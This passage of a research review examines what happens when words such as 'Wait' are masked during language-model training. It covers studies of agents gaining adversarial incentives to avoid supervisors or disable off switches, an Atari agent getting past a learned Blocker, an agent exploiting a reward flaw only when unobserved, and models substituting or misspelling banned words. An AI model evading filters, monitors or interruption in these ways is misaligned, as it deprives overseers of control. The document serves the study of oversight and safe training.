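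They prove this for a policy in which the logit of action a in state s is the product of a feature vector φ(s) and a weight vector for that action. The theorem needs two conditions. At every state the agent has visited, some valid action must be strictly better than a. The features of the unvisited state s* must also overlap with a weighted average of the features of visited states. If the policy starts out uniform over n actions, then after T updates

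π(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n,

where K is the sum of the downward pushes on the logit of a at s* over those updates. An entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices spread out, puts a floor under the probability but does not prevent the decline.

In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, agents trained without a mask began with a 0.023 probability of choosing "descend" at staircases. This dropped below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In masked agents, the probability remained between about 0.5 and 1. The final scores differed much less because the unmasked agents eventually relearned the action. With the strongest architecture, they scored 43.9, compared with 45.6 for masked agents.

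The masked agents' weakness was that they depended on the true mask. Without it, their score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal features, which stayed highly correlated between states where an action was valid and states where it was not. Because the mask had always ruled out invalid actions, the network never learned to tell these states apart. This collapse is much worse than the one in µRTS, but the test may exaggerate it. The score appears among the results for predicted masks, although these agents were never trained to predict one, so an arbitrary mask may have caused some of the drop. Agents that also learned to predict which actions were valid scored 43.2 when they used their own predictions as the mask.

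By analogy, a penalty on a word could spread to places where the developer does not object to it. If a developer penalises "Wait" only in the chain of thought, the word might also become rare in a story's dialogue in the final answer, because the same weights produce both. A mask applied in both sampling and the loss should largely avoid this, because it gives the banned logit no direct gradient, but the model then does not learn where the ban applies.

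### Which algorithms take the block into account

Huang and Ontañón's proof treats the mask as part of the policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, instead treat it as a change the environment makes to the policy's choices, and ask which learning algorithms adapt to it. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. They add a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. For a language model under a ban, these are the trained policy and the sampling policy. One of their examples is a constraint that permits only some actions and divides their probabilities by their sum,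 Z, exactly as a token mask does. Their framework also covers modifications that depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects a network before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt define two incentives that a learning algorithm can have in this setting. An algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that steer towards states where the modification is less constraining, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies that weaken the modification at the current step, for example by choosing actions that don't trigger the constraint or by having a structure that looks harmless to an inspector.

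Whether an algorithm has these incentives depends on what it optimises. The simplest objective is reward maximisation, where the best policy is the one that earns the most reward with the modification in force. Other algorithms estimate action values. An action's value in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, which these algorithms compute as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best possible next action, even if the environment would block it. Sarsa uses a next action drawn from the policy. When the environment can modify actions, this can be either the action the policy chose (virtual Sarsa) or the one the environment carried out (empirical Sarsa).

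| Objective | Algorithm tested | Response to the modification | Adversarial incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategy | Adapts to it at every step | State and policy |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Ignores it | None |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | Ignores it | None |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Adapts to later modifications, ignores the current one | State only |

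The proofs show that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be correct if the environment never modified the agent's actions. Empirical Sarsa correctly accounts for later modifications, but chooses its current action as if that action were certain to go through. Empirical Sarsa's objective does not always have a solution.

To test this, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which the agent chooses whether to do a task for real or in simulation. The environment reverses the choice 10% of the time. Completing the real task earns 2 points, and exploiting a flaw in its reward earns 3. In simulation, the same actions earn 0 and 1. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, which earns −3. An agent that always chose the real task and completed it without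 exploiting the flaw would average 1.8 points.

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor stopped them and they averaged −2.6. (The averages here follow from the rules of the environment.) Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where no one intervened, and averaged 0.6 by exploiting the flaw there. The evolution strategy, which generates variations of a policy and moves towards those that score well, averaged 2.7. Its policy completed the task without exploiting the flaw in simulation, but exploited it in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best despite their low scores, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

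*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced the other two main tests. In one, the way to the goal leads through a cell that permanently stops the agent half the time, unless the agent first takes a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. In the other, the agent can drink whisky, which gives a small reward but makes most of its later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the button alone but drank the whisky, because an algorithm that ignores a supervisor's interventions also ignores damage to its own ability to act. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but pressed the button.

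These results extend what Orseau and Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Q-learning eventually acts as if no human would interrupt it again, whereas Sarsa learns to take interruptions into account unless its update rule is changed. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for fetching a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and carries it in. A robot that treats these interruptions as part of the task learns to stay inside.

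### An agent that got past a learned filter

In these tests the block always works as specified, but *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used a filter that could make mistakes. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a human watched an agent play an Atari game and blocked every action that was about to cause a "catastrophe", which the researchers defined separately for each game. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions and take over for the rest of training. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe.

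In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on level 1. Agents often learn to do this deliberately because dying at the right moment lets them replay part of level 1, where they score more than on level 2. The Blocker stopped the usual form of this strategy, and the death rate was very low early in training. After 16 million frames, it rose almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it there. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed because this position looked unlike its training examples. They spent 20 minutes correcting errors in those examples and retrained it, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

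Random exploration, not a deliberate search for weaknesses in the Blocker, produced a death that the Blocker missed. The death increased the score, and the update made such deaths more likely. This can happen whenever the blocked behaviour is rewarding and the filter misses some versions of it. A ban on "Wait" meets both conditions if rechecking improves answers, because "Hold on" introduces a recheck just as well. Of the experiments on blocked agents described here, this one comes closest to learned evasion. Applying this result to language models is an inference, and the penalty may have contributed by reducing the reward for the blocked versions.

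The Pong agent never completely stopped trying blocked actions. It attempted about one catastrophe per 100 episodes, and even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts became much rarer when Saunders and colleagues set the learning rate to zero, which suggests that continued training kept erasing what the agent had learned. An agent that avoids an action receives no further penalties to reinforce the avoidance. A model's preference for a banned word could return in the same way, so a developer who finds that the preference has disappeared may need to check again after further training.

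### From game moves to words

Game masks remove moves that achieve nothing, whereas a word ban may remove the most useful continuation. In that case, the theorem on suppressed actions no longer applies, because it assumes that a better alternative to the action always exists. A µRTS agent without its mask scores lower because it wastes turns on invalid moves, but a language model that still prefers "Wait" might score higher once the developer lifts the ban. The game agents also began with no particular preference for invalid moves, though they still made many of them without the mask, while a language model may start with 60% of its probability on the banned word.

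An invalid game move also has no content that the agent could express another way, so the µRTS and Craftax experiments provide no evidence about substitution or codes.

Langlois and Everitt's main results do not cover the policy-gradient methods that developers use to train language models. Huang and Ontañón's proof partly fills this gap. If the code applies the mask in both sampling and the loss, the update follows the gradient of expected reward with the mask in force. That expected reward is the reward maximisation objective, which allows both adversarial incentives. A model would be responding to the adversarial state incentive if it replaced full calculations with shortcuts because the ban makes the calculations less reliable. Choosing "Hold on" where "Wait" is blocked resembles a response to the adversarial policy incentive. *Discovering Agents* (2022) likewise notes that an agent whose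 decisions a human can override will generally do worse if it ignores how the override works.

This is an inference about the direction of the gradient. Clipping, a KL term and a limited number of samples can all keep training from reaching the policy with the highest reward. The objective also does not reward the model for dropping its preference for "Wait", because the mask makes the text, and so the reward, the same with or without that preference.

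*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that a step contributes no gradient to the update when a supervisor replaces the agent's action with one from a fixed policy. The agent can remain unreliable in states that often trigger the supervisor. The gradient is also zero when a grammar leaves only one legal token and the loss is masked, because that token's masked probability is 1 whatever the weights are.

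If the code leaves the mask out of the loss, none of the four objectives clearly applies. The nearest evidence comes from an extra experiment in which Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the environment tended to carry out the actions to which the policy gave the lowest probability. The evolution strategy learned to prefer the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost equally between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, slightly below Q-learning's −0.46. Langlois and Everitt leave a full explanation to future work. This modification is very different from a word ban, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that a policy-gradient method will either ignore a modification or learn the best response to it.

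In the off-switch environment, Leike and colleagues found that A2C, a policy-gradient agent, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions. They attributed such differences to whether an algorithm learns on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction is not a reliable guide, since virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ignores modifications to its actions.

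Switching to an algorithm that ignores modifications would not solve the problem for a permanent ban. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa require the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often, which a fixed ban list prevents. Orseau and Armstrong meet a similar requirement by interrupting the agent with a probability that stays below 1 during training and approaches 1 only in the limit. A developer could meet the convergence requirement by lifting the ban in a small share of rollouts, but the model would then also be trained on text that contains the banned word. Orseau and Armstrong also say it is unclear whether policy-search methods can be made safely interruptible.

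## What models write when words are blocked but nothing is trained

A blocked word usually has a synonym, unlike a blocked game move. Masked text can therefore keep the content that the developer wanted to remove, and a model trained on that text would learn from whatever replaced the word. Several studies have blocked words in already trained models and examined what the models wrote instead.

### Forbidden words in Czech translation

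Researchers in machine translation ran into this problem before reasoning models existed. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023), Jon, Variš and colleagues gave English-to-Czech models lists of words to avoid. This is hard in Czech because most nouns, adjectives and verbs take many endings, and a list usually contains only one. In one task, the model translated a sentence, and the researchers listed every word in the result that was missing from a human reference translation. The model then translated the sentence again without those words.

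Jon and colleagues looked most closely at a model that had learned to follow such lists. The forbidden words stood after the source sentence in its input, and its training examples showed translations without them. This is not a mask, since the model could still write any word. On a standard news test set, 9% of the forbidden words appeared again exactly as listed. When the researchers reduced all words to their dictionary forms before comparing, the figure rose to 34%. About a quarter of the forbidden words had therefore come back with a different ending. (The figures are approximate, because the software sometimes gave the same word two different dictionary forms.)

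In one sentence with eight forbidden words, the model got around four by changing the ending and a fifth by changing the spelling, from "diskusi" to "diskuzi". In another, it put a quotation mark directly before a forbidden word, which made the tokeniser split the word into pieces that no longer matched those on the list.

As a remedy, Jon and colleagues trained a second model on lists of word stems instead of full forms. The share of forbidden words that appeared in another form fell from 25% to 17%, but the share that appeared unchanged rose from 9% to 22%, so more forbidden words appeared overall. Translation quality also dropped, from 38.5 to 36.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

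They also tested a hard block, which drops any partial translation as soon as it contains a complete forbidden word. In a paraphrasing task, they banned every content word of the first translation, and 9% of the banned words still appeared. A word would get past such a filter if it were capitalised or split into tokens differently, and the count ignored capitalisation, so it included capitalised versions. The BLEU score fell from 46.5 to 8.7. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because even a good paraphrase overlaps less with the references, but a second quality measure that relies less on exact wording also fell nearly to zero.

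### Blocking "wait" in reasoning models

Yu and colleagues applied a true mask to two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Besides "wait" and "hmm", their list includes "maybe", "I", "we", "let", "try" and "using", because these words often open sentences in which a model reconsiders its work. In a separate condition, they left the sampler unchanged and prompted the model to use formal, objective language and avoid the listed words.

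They tested both models on two general reasoning benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro), the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024 and the 1,319 grade-school word problems of GSM8K. As controls, they masked random words and words that matched the reflection words in frequency. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs.

| Model and condition | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
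|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no block | 63.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 91.2 |
| 7B, reflection words masked | 66.0 | 41.5 | 23.4 | 89.5 |
| 7B, random words masked | 61.5 | 39.0 | 20.1 | 88.8 |
| 7B, frequency-matched words masked | 64.9 | 39.4 | 20.5 | 88.4 |
| 7B, request in the prompt | 61.6 | 32.7 | 23.3 | 87.7 |
| 1.5B, no block | 28.0 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 78.6 |
| 1.5B, reflection words masked | 28.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 75.6 |
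| 1.5B, request in the prompt | 33.1 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 78.2 |

The mask raised the larger 7B model's accuracy on three of the four benchmarks and lowered it slightly on GSM8K. With 16 attempts per problem, this model solved 58.8% of the AIME problems at least once with the mask and 48.1% without it. The mask cut the smaller model's AIME score by a third.

Masking the reflection words gave better results than masking either set of control words, for both models and on every benchmark. Yu and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to reflection words. However, the random control list contains "total", "value", "first", "left" and "result", which are hard to do without in a word problem, so the difference may partly reflect how useful the masked words are.

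The limit of 4,096 tokens per answer is another reason for caution. Much larger models write 12,000 tokens or more on a typical AIME problem. If the 7B model often reached the limit before finishing, a mask that shortened its answers would raise its score without improving its reasoning.

To find out whether the models still checked their work, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, sort the responses by whether they contained reflection during the reasoning, after the answer, both or neither. They defined reflection as verifying or revising the work, such as by recalculating a step or trying another method, and instructed GPT-5.4-mini to ignore mere expressions of doubt or confidence.

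They then compared the labels for the same problems before and after the intervention. For the 7B model on GSM8K, almost no responses moved from reflective to non-reflective under the mask. Most changes were from one kind of reflection to another, such as from checking during the reasoning to checking after the answer. In one masked response, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding. Rereading the problem", and then corrected its answer.

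On GSM8K, the request in the prompt reduced checking, moving a large share of the 7B model's reflective responses into the non-reflective category. But it didn't reliably remove the words, and on MMLU-Pro "wait" became more frequent than with no request. The mask removed the words but left the checking in place, so on GSM8K it would do little for a developer who wants a model to stop second-guessing itself.

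These results depend on the judge, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge may be biased. One likely bias works against their finding. Most of the examples of reflection in the judge's instructions contain the word "Wait", so a judge that relied on surface cues would have missed reflection in masked text and overstated the drop. The judge may also have been biased in the other direction, if it counted ordinary intermediate steps as checks. The GSM8K result is also one of two comparisons that Yu and colleagues chose as representative of a larger set. Across benchmarks, the smaller model's reflection was more sensitive to suppression. Yu and colleagues suggest that larger models have more paraphrases available. If so, current frontier models, which have far more than 7 billion parameters, should substitute even more easily.

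### Shorter reasoning at similar accuracy

In an earlier study, *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a similar mask to save computation. To build the word list for their method, NoWait, they ran the reasoning model QwQ-32B 32 times on the AIME 2025 problems and collected the words that most often marked a change of direction. The list has 17 entries, including "but", "however", "check", "verify" and "another". The sampler blocks every token that contains one of these words, except accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

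The table shows accuracy before and after the block for three models trained with reinforcement learning, with the change in reasoning length in brackets.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (−30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (−31%) |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (−28%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (−26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (−13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (−14%) |

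Blocking the words consistently made responses shorter, while the changes in accuracy on AIME were too small to mean much. With 30 problems and five runs, a difference of two percentage points is three answers out of 150. Prompting the models to skip their reasoning was far more damaging, cutting QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 66.7% to 40%. The block worked less well on some visual tasks. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, wrote 60% less on one benchmark but lost 7 points of accuracy.

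Wang and colleagues also found that models still check their work when words are blocked. They compared two of Qwen3-32B's solutions to the same competition problem. Without the block, the model derived essentially the same algebra five times, with phrases such as "let me check again" in between. With the block, it discarded a false root immediately after factoring, then tested its answer once in both original equations. This is a single case, and no one counted the checks across the whole test set, but it agrees with the GSM8K result and suggests that blocking words can reduce repetition while leaving the more useful checks intact.

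Three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, did much worse, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distillation. They argue that a model that learned to reason by imitating finished texts depends on the phrases in those texts, whereas one trained with reinforcement learning does not. But the distilled models were also the smallest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size. The 7B model that Yu and colleagues tested was distilled too, and it gained slightly on AIME 2024, though under a much tighter length limit.

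Based on these results, if a developer masked "wait" in training rollouts, the rollouts at the start of training would be somewhat shorter than unmasked ones and about as accurate. Many would still contain the rechecking that "wait" used to introduce.

### How a mask can lead into a poor continuation

Masking can produce worse text than this, because it can let a model start text that it cannot finish well. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a small example. When prompted to write a binary string ending in 1, Mixtral-8x7B did so about 90% of the time without a mask. When a grammar mask allowed only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1, the model ended its string with a 1 only 30% of the time, even though eight of the 17 allowed strings end in 1.

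The problem starts with the first digit, where the model gives 0 and 1 about equal probability. The grammar permits both, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities. But once the model has written 0, the only permitted string is 00000, which does not follow the prompt. In this example, the model writes each zero with probability 0.45 and stops after the last one with probability 0.00000001. Without the mask, the whole string has a probability of about two in ten billion, but with the mask, the model writes it about half the time. If the developer discarded invalid outputs instead, 00000 would almost never appear. The earlier example with three binary digits shows the same distortion, but there masking made one string only twice as common as the others.

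To reproduce the distribution of whole valid outputs, a sampler would have to choose each token w after a given prefix with probability proportional to

P(w | prefix) × c(prefix, w),

where P is the model's own probability and c is the chance that the model, if it continued freely from there, would end up with a permitted text. Park and colleagues call c the expected future grammaticality. A mask in effect replaces c with 1 whenever any permitted continuation exists, however improbable, and with 0 otherwise. Computing c exactly is infeasible for a language model, because it would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

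A word ban has the same effect when the word consists of several tokens. Suppose a model begins "Alternatively" with probability 0.3 and then completes it 99% of the time. If the sampler blocks only the last token, the model still starts the word in 30% of texts and has to finish it another way, perhaps as "Alternative". If the developer instead discarded every text containing the full word, the model would have started the word and finished it another way in only 0.003/0.703, or about 0.4%, of the remaining texts.

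Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme ban in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter A and masked every token that would have introduced one. The output refers to "investiging computionl modeles" and the workings of "the brn", and parts of it contain Cyrillic characters. The model had not been trained to misspell or to switch alphabets. Presumably it began words such as "brain" as usual, and the mask then blocked the rest.

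The researchers expected some outputs to respect the ban only technically, so they asked human raters to flag text that avoided the letter by adding accents, switching to another language or using Cyrillic lookalikes. The mangled spelling came from the method of blocking, since the same model could write fluently without the letter when the sampler went back several tokens after each violation instead of replacing only the last one. With that method, the summary began "The history of intelligent technology unfolds through key milestones in computing", which also avoids the phrase "artificial intelligence" but uses ordinary words.

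### How much the distortion costs

Park and colleagues measured the distortion in Mistral-7B on 36 problems, most of which required a small program that fit a given grammar. They compared plain masking with a sampler that records which beginnings led to dead ends and gradually corrects its estimate of c. The correction did not always help. On one problem it produced 1,588 right answers in 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for masking, but on another it produced 69, compared with 363 for masking. A mask can happen to push the model towards a good answer, so more distortion does not always mean worse answers.

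Later work corrects the distribution with less computation. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar and trained a small model to predict which would turn out valid. This prediction replaces c at each step. The method reduced the divergence from the correct distribution to between a quarter and a fifth of what masking alone produces, and took at most 25% longer. The error that plain masking leaves is therefore largely predictable from the state of the grammar and the next token.

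*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* measured how accurately Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote database queries under different sampling methods. Plain masking with a single draft gave the right result for 59.8% of questions. Accuracy rose to 67.2% with eight parallel drafts, reweighted at each step towards the correct distribution, and to 69.1% when the sampler also estimated which continuations were likely to end well. In a separate test with JSON function calls, almost 5% of masked outputs were invalid even with four reweighted drafts, because a mask can keep permitting another opening bracket until the length limit cuts the text off.

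Blocking tokens does the most harm when the rule forbids something the model regularly uses. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) had six models write programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks data types. A mask blocked every token that an automatic checker marked as invalid, but the checker was stricter than the language. For example, it rejected calls to functions defined later in the program, which TypeScript allows. At the lowest temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the problems without the mask and 72.3% with it.

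One problem is to count the palindromes up to a given number. Without the mask, a small model called a function named isPalindrome and defined it at the end of the program. With the mask, it could write "is" but not "Palindrome", so it completed the name as isNaN, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program then compiled but gave wrong answers. The model also tried to put the palindrome test in a new function, isN, but the program never used it. In other attempts, the same forced choice made the model repeat itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

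Biagiola and colleagues traced the damage to cases where the checker blocked code the model would otherwise have written. Of the 4,231 compiling programs that the small model wrote without the mask, the checker would have rejected 982. On problems the model solved both with and without the mask, it assigned about equal probability to the two sets of programs.

They then varied the rule directly, using TOML, a simple format for configuration files. A grammar that accepts all valid TOML raised the small model's rate of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1%. Removing comments from the grammar made no difference. But forbidding the optional space before the equals sign reduced the rate for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a much larger model with 80 billion parameters, from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. The space carries no meaning in TOML, so the model could still express everything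 it needed to, but it adapted badly when the rule blocked its usual formatting.

Masked samples can contain fluent substitutes, broken words, valid but incorrect programs and endless repetition. The mix depends on how often the ban removes a token the model would otherwise have chosen. Reinforcement learning would give most of the failures a low score, but distillation would pass them on to the student unless the developer filtered them out.

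### Telling a substitute from a learned workaround

A model that has not been trained on masked text already rechecks its work when "wait" is blocked, and writes fragments in Cyrillic when a letter is blocked. The Czech models had learned to obey word lists, but no one had rewarded them for using inflected forms to get around one. Any of these behaviours appearing after training on masked text is therefore not, by itself, evidence that training taught the model to evade the ban. To show that, the trained model would have to recheck after "Hold on" more often than the untrained model does under the same mask, or still do so frequently after the developer lifts the mask.

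The comparison matters even for strange spellings, which look most like a deliberate code. By the earlier arithmetic, readable substitutes should spread first because they start out more common. A ban on a single letter may reverse that order, since it blocks most readable substitutes and makes strange spellings common from the first sample. Reinforcement learning could then make those spellings more common still if they helped the model reach the right answer.

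## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on masked rollouts

Few published experiments train a language model on masked rollouts and then remove the mask. Two blocked "wait" during training and lifted the block for testing. Others used a grammar or a list of valid codes to mask tokens during both training and testing. All were designed to make output shorter or more accurate, and none tested for evasion, so they provide indirect evidence about whether models learn to evade a ban.

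### Blocking hesitant uses of "wait"

Reasoning models often recheck a step that is already correct and simply confirm it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to remove these checks while keeping useful ones. They had a larger model label the reasoning steps in solutions to 500 mathematics problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The labels matched human labels 80.6% of the time. Steps that only confirmed earlier work tended to start with a word that the model had given a fairly low probability, which suggests it could as easily have moved on.

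They therefore block "Wait" and "wait" only where the model gives the token a probability below a threshold (0.3 in the main training runs). In the running example, "Wait" has a probability of 0.6 and would not be blocked. If its probability were 0.2, the sampler would remove it, leaving a permitted mass Z of 0.8. As a result, the mask changes the text much less than a full ban would.

The reward comes from the earlier EfficientReasoning method. Wrong answers get zero reward, and correct answers get less the longer they are, with a coefficient α setting how much length matters. Because being shorter raises the reward only for correct answers, Liu and colleagues wanted to block the word only in rollouts that would turn out correct. Correctness can't be determined before a rollout is sampled, so they blocked the word in a random 25% of rollouts. They trained only the 1.5B model and tested it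 without the block on AIME 2024, MATH500 (500 competition-style problems) and GSM8K. The table gives the average accuracy and the average length in tokens. Before training, the model averaged 63.2% accuracy and 7,211 tokens.

| Length pressure α | Accuracy, no block in training | Length | Accuracy, block in 25% of rollouts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66.6 | 4,293 | 65.7 | 3,613 |
| 0.1 | 65.0 | 5,117 | 63.6 | 3,595 |
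| 0.2 | 64.2 | 4,240 | 62.4 | 3,316 |
| 0.4 | 55.9 | 3,592 | 61.1 | 3,022 |

At every α, the model trained with the block wrote less than the model trained without it. It was slightly less accurate at the three milder settings and clearly more accurate at the strongest one. At about 3,600 tokens, the model trained with the block and mild pressure scored 65.7%, compared with 55.9% for the model trained with strong pressure alone. Training on masked rollouts therefore seems to have had some effect that remained after the mask was removed.

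The size of the effect is uncertain. Without the block, raising α from 0.05 to 0.1 made answers about 800 tokens longer when it should have shortened them, so two runs can differ by that much for no clear reason. The averages also weight each benchmark equally, and AIME answers are by far the longest, so the 30 AIME problems account for about 580 of the 680 tokens saved at the mildest setting.

Liu and colleagues also varied the threshold and the share of blocked rollouts, keeping α at 0.05.

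| Threshold | Share of rollouts with the block | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 0% | 66.6 | 4,293 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 63.9 | 5,273 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 65.2 | 3,630 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 63.9 | 4,059 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 64.8 | 3,895 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 65.5 | 4,390 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 65.7 | 3,613 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 64.8 | 5,342 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 62.3 | 3,593 |

All eight blocked settings were less accurate than no block, and three of them also produced longer answers. When the same researchers blocked "wait" in the untrained model, raising the threshold steadily shortened its answers. This pattern disappeared after training, which they attribute to the unpredictability of reinforcement learning. They chose their main setting, 0.3 and 25%, by comparing the eight on the test benchmarks, so the result at α = 0.05 is the best of eight attempts.

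When the block applied to every rollout, accuracy fell below the untrained model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that the block also shortened the wrong answers, which made them less useful as examples of what to avoid. Another possible cause is that a "wait" whose probability drops below 0.3 disappears from all rollouts, so training cannot reinforce it even if it helps. When the block applies to only a quarter of rollouts, the word still appears in the others and can regain its probability if rechecking helps.

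The shorter answers after training suggest that the model did less of something, but they don't show whether it stopped rechecking or only stopped saying "wait". Liu and colleagues do not count "wait" or any other reflection word after training. Their appendices test blocks on "but" and "alternatively" as well, but only in untrained models, and they leave the interaction between several blocked words to future work. The model had other ways to introduce a check. When they let it continue four times from one point where it had written "Wait", two of the continuations started with "Let me double-check" and "Just to make sure". Liu and colleagues expect other words to introduce the necessary checks when the sampler removes "wait".

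### Blocking eight expressions in half the rollouts

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1.5B model with a much stricter mask. For each problem, the model wrote four rollouts freely and four without "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "okay", "alternatively", "maybe", "but" and "however". The model strongly prefers some of these words. In the 100 responses that used "wait" most often, the word had an average probability of 0.88 where it occurred, so banning it would leave a permitted mass of only 0.12. Liu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 would have allowed most of these uses.

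The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO is the ordinary training method, with no mask.

| Condition | Accuracy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.9 | 6,105 |
| Untrained, words blocked in the test | 44.0 | 4,234 |
| GRPO | 46.6 | 5,724 |
| Ding and colleagues' method | 47.9 | 5,162 |

Blocking the listed words in the untrained model saved 1,871 tokens. The model trained on groups in which half the rollouts were masked saved about half as many with no block in place, and the model trained with ordinary GRPO saved about a fifth as many. The difference between the two trained models can't be attributed to the masked rollouts alone, because Ding and colleagues also changed the update. They doubled the advantage of successful masked rollouts, doubled the negative advantage of the listed words in failed free rollouts, and ignored those words in successful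 free rollouts whenever a masked rollout had also solved the problem.

Ding and colleagues also changed how clipping applies to the listed words. With the usual clipping range, GRPO stops lowering the probability of a token in a failed rollout once it has fallen by 20%, which for "wait" would be from 0.88 to about 0.70. They replaced the recorded probability of every listed word with 0.125, so the update keeps lowering the word's probability until it reaches 0.1. For a "wait" at 0.88, this also raises the starting ratio of current to recorded probability from 1 to about 7. Combined with the doubled advantage, this makes the initial push down on "wait" about 14 times as strong as in GRPO. These changes amount to a penalty on the words, and no run used the mask alone.

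The length limit also favoured the masked rollouts. Ding and colleagues selected training problems on which the model's answers averaged more than 8,192 tokens, then limited the training context to 8,192. A rollout that hits the limit before giving its answer can't earn the reward for a correct answer. A masked rollout could therefore earn a higher reward because it finished within the limit, even if rechecking would have helped under a longer one.

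Like Liu and colleagues, they don't report how often the trained model used the listed words or whether phrases such as "let me verify" became more common. Their list includes "hold on", the substitute in the earlier example, so a model that still rechecked its work would have had to use other wording.

### What mixing masked and free rollouts changes

Both experiments on "wait" mix masked and unmasked rollouts, so the training code can compare them directly. Whether the model keeps using the word then depends on the reward.

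In the running example, rollouts succeed 90% of the time after "Wait", 80% after "So" and 40% after "Thus". If "Wait" is banned in half the rollouts, it appears in 30% of all rollouts, and the average success rate is 76%. With an unmasked loss and no importance weights, the push on its logit is 0.3 × (0.90 − 0.76) = +0.042, almost as strong as the +0.048 from ordinary training without a mask. Training on masked rollouts alone would give zero if the baseline were their own average success rate.

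Now suppose a length limit cuts off so many of the "Wait" rollouts that only 60% of them succeed. The average falls to 67% and the push becomes 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.67) = −0.021. Mixed groups therefore teach the model to drop a banned word if rollouts containing it score below the group's average, and to keep it if they score above. This makes mixed groups a poor stand-in for a permanent ban, under which a substitute such as "Hold on" competes only with other permitted continuations. In a mixed group, the substitute also competes with "Wait", which serves the same purpose and starts out far more common, so training selects less strongly for workarounds.

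### Training under a grammar

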